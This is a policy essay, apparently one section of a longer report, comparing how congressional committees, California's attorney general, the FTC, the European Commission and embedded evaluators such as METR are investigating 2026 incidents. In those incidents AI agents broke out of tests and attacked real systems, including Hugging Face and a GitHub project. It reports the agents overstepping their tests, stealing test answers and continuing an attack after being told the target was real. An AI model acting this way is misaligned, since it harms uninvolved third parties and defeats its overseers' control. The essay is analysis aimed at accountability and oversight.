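A new board could hardly start work before 2027, and others were already investigating. By early December 2026, a Senate subcommittee, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, had opened inquiries that covered OpenAI. The European Commission had reportedly sent OpenAI questions, and Anthropic had given METR's staff desks and laptops. If these bodies can establish why AI agents attack strangers' computers, and tell other developers, Congress could avoid paying for another agency.

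| | Can compel | Must prove | May publish | Had produced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | Nothing, but the inquiry must serve a legislative purpose | Almost anything | Letters and hearings |
| California's attorney general | Documents and testimony, before and during a lawsuit | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, or a public nuisance | Allegations at once, evidence as the court allows | A subpoena and a lawsuit |
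| FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | Unfair or deceptive practices | Little during an investigation, more in an industry study | Confirmation that it was investigating |
| European Commission | Information, documents and access to models | A breach of the EU's AI Act | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Invited evaluators | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever their agreement allows | METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic |

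### Congress

Congress has the widest power to ask questions. A committee can subpoena evidence about any subject on which Congress might pass a law, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in congressional proceedings. Enforcing a subpoena takes longer, because the full House or Senate normally has to vote and then rely on prosecutors or a court.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, began by sending Altman a letter on September 9 with 16 detailed questions and a request for internal records by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He called it reckless to have continued testing after the first signs of trouble. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quoted his complaint that even what was known came from the limited information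 OpenAI had let its chosen auditors see. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately about the agents' use of public websites. Neither letter was a subpoena, so OpenAI could decide how much to say, as it had when Casar wrote in August.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. The witnesses included METR president Chris Painter, Apollo Research chief executive Marius Hobbhahn and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Painter told senators that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that he wanted the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards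 work and what has gone wrong.

Other witnesses wanted Congress to make access compulsory. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed requiring developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties, and Hobbhahn proposed legally requiring them to admit independent researchers throughout a model's development. Hobbhahn had an interest in his proposal because Apollo might do some of that work, but under it developers could at least no longer refuse access.

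The hearing produced more proposals than facts. The witnesses could explain how agents behave, but they couldn't tell the senators why OpenAI's leaders had missed the warnings in May and June. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Congress can do much better than this. The day before the hearing, in a paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) proposed that the inquiry evaluate systemic failures as a basis for meaningful regulation (*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*). The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good precedent. After two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee spent 18 months examining how Boeing had designed the aircraft and how the FAA had approved it. The committee obtained Boeing's internal messages and published a damning report. Three months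 later Congress changed the certification law, which an investigation board could not have done.

But crash investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia were already working out how the aircraft had come down, so the House committee did not have to. With AI agents, a committee would have to do the technical work itself or find someone who could, and most committee staff are lawyers and policy specialists. Committees also change leaders, and Hawley will lose his chair in January, less than four months after he opened the inquiry.

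### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), the state says that OpenAI sent back a 14-page letter and no documents. A subpoena often starts a dispute over access, which a company with good lawyers can prolong for months.

On November 16, Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the documents, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial.

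Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautioned that these are cases reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Loss of control" could cover anything from one agent reaching a forbidden website to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI may have used different definitions for the two counts. Still, a public official with legal powers obtained a number about three times as high as the one the public had. An investigator would want to go through the cases one by one, but Bonta needs only enough of them to win his lawsuit.

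Bonta has made two claims against OpenAI. The first is that it misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other people's systems, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that such testing exposes companies, public bodies and people online to dangers that its benefits cannot justify.

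The nuisance claim looks like the harder one to win, since the known damage from the breach was modest and fell mainly on one company. It might still succeed, because California courts have extended nuisance law before, notably against companies that had promoted lead paint.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person a misleading statement had reached, the total might be enormous. The order to change OpenAI's practices probably matters more than the penalties.

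OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own agents, which supports OpenAI's point about its rivals but is not much of a defence for OpenAI. Bonta, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, rejected the science-fiction version of the story and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

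No court has ruled on any of this. A trial could bring out emails and sworn testimony that METR never had. A settlement may bring a payment and a list of promises but no public finding about what happened. Even a complete victory for the state would leave out much of what other developers need to know, because the state can win by showing that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and its assurances misleading, without explaining why training had produced agents that would attack a real company.

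Other states have taken an interest too, and a coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said the company had "released" an experimental model in July, when in fact the model escaped during an internal test. A published official account would make such mistakes less likely.

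### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's inquiry has the advantage of covering the whole industry. On September 30 an agency spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing formal demands for documents and testimony, which the agency can ask a court to enforce. The inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure in July.

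The FTC has to prove that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. That test is hard to apply to agents that stole test answers from another business. A deception case would fit the facts more easily, but it would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers about safety, and the FTC could win without learning much about the agents.

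The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quoted Ferguson as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That is a sound rule for deciding who should pay, but it misdescribes the Hugging Face breach, because the attack went outside the agents' instructions. An accident investigator would want to examine a tool that did something other than what it was told.

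FTC investigations are normally confidential. As of October 1, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). If it drops the case, the public may never learn what the companies told it.

The FTC does have a power better suited to learning. It can order companies to file special reports for a study of their industry, without accusing any of them, and publish the results with trade secrets removed. In 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their cloud partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study of agents that escape from tests would be about as close as Congress could get to an investigation board without passing a law. The FTC mainly employs lawyers and economists, so it would have to hire or borrow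 people who could read the transcripts. A company that had just received a demand from the agency's enforcement staff might also doubt that the study was only meant to gather information.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has stronger powers over AI developers than any American body. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. Its access to models is particularly valuable because METR could not run OpenAI's prototype in August.

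By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Some lawyers argue that it cannot, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test meets this description once the agents are inside another company's servers. But the act defines real-world testing as testing a developer does to gather data outside the laboratory, which doesn't seem to cover an accidental escape.

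The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, though OpenAI might answer that it had been testing an internal version. Sol ran only about 5% of the agents. An unreleased prototype ran the rest, and the lawyers may well be right about that model. An inquiry limited to Sol would be a poor way to investigate the breach because it would leave out most of the agents.

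If the Commission can investigate despite the exemption, it will look for violations of the act. It might also explain the causes, and its findings would probably influence American companies because they sell to Europeans. But Congress would be relying on a foreign regulator to learn what happened in San Francisco.

### Outsiders by invitation

On September 29 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They committed to independent outside auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, though Walker noted that its rules resembled what the companies were already doing. The White House called the accord "morally binding", but Blumenthal said at a hearing the next day that a company could stop being morally bound.

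Anthropic went further than the accord. It plans to admit what it calls embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer and can watch training, talk to staff and see how the developer builds and uses its models. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

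Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publishing rights and much better access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so evaluators had evidently bargained hard.

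UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank can't choose its examiner or ask it to leave, as Anthropic can with METR. However, METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, because examination reports are normally secret.

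Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the lab they evaluate, a rule most accountants would accept.

METR's publications show how much the terms can vary, even at one company in one autumn. On October 20 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of that report, under an agreement that predated the embedded scheme. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. There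 is no reason to distrust the result. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known about the review, and a reader can't tell how many other reviews have been vetoed.

On November 5 METR published the results of an 11-week inquiry into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The inquiry was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the accompanying review, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed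 the company's early-warning threshold, which suggests it was not simply deferring to Anthropic.

Readers of the main report still had to take a lot on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Disclosing that findings were redacted is better than hiding it, but other developers still can't learn from them.

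METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR previously needed companies' approval to publish some of its evaluations. The terms have since improved because the companies agreed to change them, and the companies could change their minds.

Preparing evidence for invited outsiders can also lead a developer to find things it has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR had not yet read any of that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*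 (2026).

The most informative experiment of the autumn concerned an incident for which a public body held the evidence from the start. In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model tried to attack a real software project. It continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Anthropic later restarted the model from a point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. This is good evidence that the fault lay partly in the model and not only in the test. An investigation board would want this kind of result after every serious incident, but could not get it by subpoenaing documents or hearing a day of testimony.

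### The case for liability first

Hawley would start with product liability law. He told the hearing that every other manufacturer has to pay when its product hurts someone, and that he saw no reason to treat AI developers differently. He scorned executives who warn that their technology is out of control and then ask for an antitrust exemption.

It is a strong case. A developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to buy a better sandbox now, without waiting two years for a board to recommend one. Victims get money, which no investigation board can give them. A lawsuit can force people to answer questions under oath from a lawyer who is trying to win. It also doesn't require creating an agency that the next president might empty, which is a considerable advantage after what happened to the cyber board.

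But someone has to bring the case and prove it. At a panel in October, Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, argued that lawyers would pursue the company, not the model. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explained that to win a negligence claim they would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and by that failure caused an injury the law recognises. The failed attempt on the Education Department's website injured nobody, so there may be no claim to bring, even if other developers could learn from it. Even a victim with a good claim may prefer to settle quietly or preserve a business relationship.

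Ohm wanted Congress to make legal claims easier. He suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act already allows some victims to sue, but it is aimed mainly at people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack anyone. He also proposed strict liability for serious physical injury or death, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki or the Australian portal, but it would be a sensible preparation for more harmful incidents.

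The panel also discussed compulsory insurance, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Insurers would then have their own reasons to demand safer tests. They would also need to know how often agents escape and why. Nobody can currently give them reliable figures, so on this point at least, liability works better if someone has established the facts first.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful

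Most engineers, and certainly their lawyers, know that if an engineer writes "we saw this in May and did nothing" in an internal review, a jury may one day read it.

OpenAI was fairly candid in August about the warnings it had missed. Attorney General Bonta now accuses it of having missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack. He is entitled to do so, and ignoring a company's admissions would serve the public badly. But the next developer with an embarrassing timeline may disclose less because it and its lawyers will have noticed how OpenAI was treated.

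A common response is to run the internal review through those lawyers and claim privilege. Even METR, in Anthropic's highest tier, can't see privileged material. A developer could therefore give evaluators desks and laptops and still withhold the best account of what went wrong.

Enforcers can also put pressure on the evaluators. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to include METR in its demands for information and testimony, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The request makes sense because METR probably knows more about these incidents than anyone outside the companies. But companies will show METR less if government lawyers may obtain whatever it learns.

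Companies also have reasons to shade their explanations even when they face no lawsuit. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence that Claude had bad goals, and later walked this back. The first explanation was partly true, since someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet, but it also made the product look sound. Protection from lawsuits would not remove the temptation to favor such explanations, so an investigator needs the transcripts as well as people's trust.

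The obvious remedy is to promise that candour will not be held against anyone, but the objection is that companies could then gain immunity by confessing. Congress made that mistake in 1987, when it granted Oliver North, a White House aide, limited immunity so that he would testify about the secret sale of arms to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony, which had informed the public about the sale, might also have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors then dropped the case.

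### Running both at once

The way to avoid this is to protect only what people tell the investigator. Suppose a federal board had been investigating the Hugging Face breach while Bonta prepared his lawsuit.

- **The alert of June 27.** OpenAI's record of this warning existed before any inquiry. The board and Bonta could both demand it, and giving the board a copy would not protect the original.
- **The interview.** A member of the on-call team tells the board why the team advised that the test need not stop. Bonta could not obtain that interview, but he could question the same person himself under the ordinary rules. Lying to the board would be a crime.
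- **The experiments.** The board reruns the prototype under supervision and publishes how often it attacks. Both sides could use the figures in court, and neither would need its own copy of a dangerous model.
- **The conclusion.** The board names the probable cause. Anyone could read it, but no one could put it before a jury, as with the NTSB's reports.

Bonta would lose very little under these rules. He could still get every document he could have obtained without them, and he would also have better technical evidence and a published account to guide his investigation. He would still have to prove his own case, and OpenAI's liability would not change.

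The board should not be able to grant immunity from prosecution. A company cannot withhold records on the ground that they might incriminate it, but its executives and engineers can refuse to incriminate themselves. If Hawley and Murphy's bill exposed executives to prison, some of them would stay silent, and the board would have to investigate without their testimony, as the NTSB did without a full account from the door team.

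The NTSB also finished that inquiry while Boeing faced other federal investigations and lawsuits from passengers. The overlap caused friction, as Boeing's press briefing showed, but neither the lawsuits nor the safety inquiry had to wait for the other to finish.

Some of the conflict would remain. Engineers would still speak cautiously, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use a published finding to work out which questions to ask. A victim might also lose a case for lack of something a witness had told the board in confidence. That risk seems worth taking when agents have only stolen the answers to a test. It would be much harder to defend if someone had died, and Congress could let a judge read the interview in private and release it if a fair trial required it, as judges can already do with cockpit recordings.
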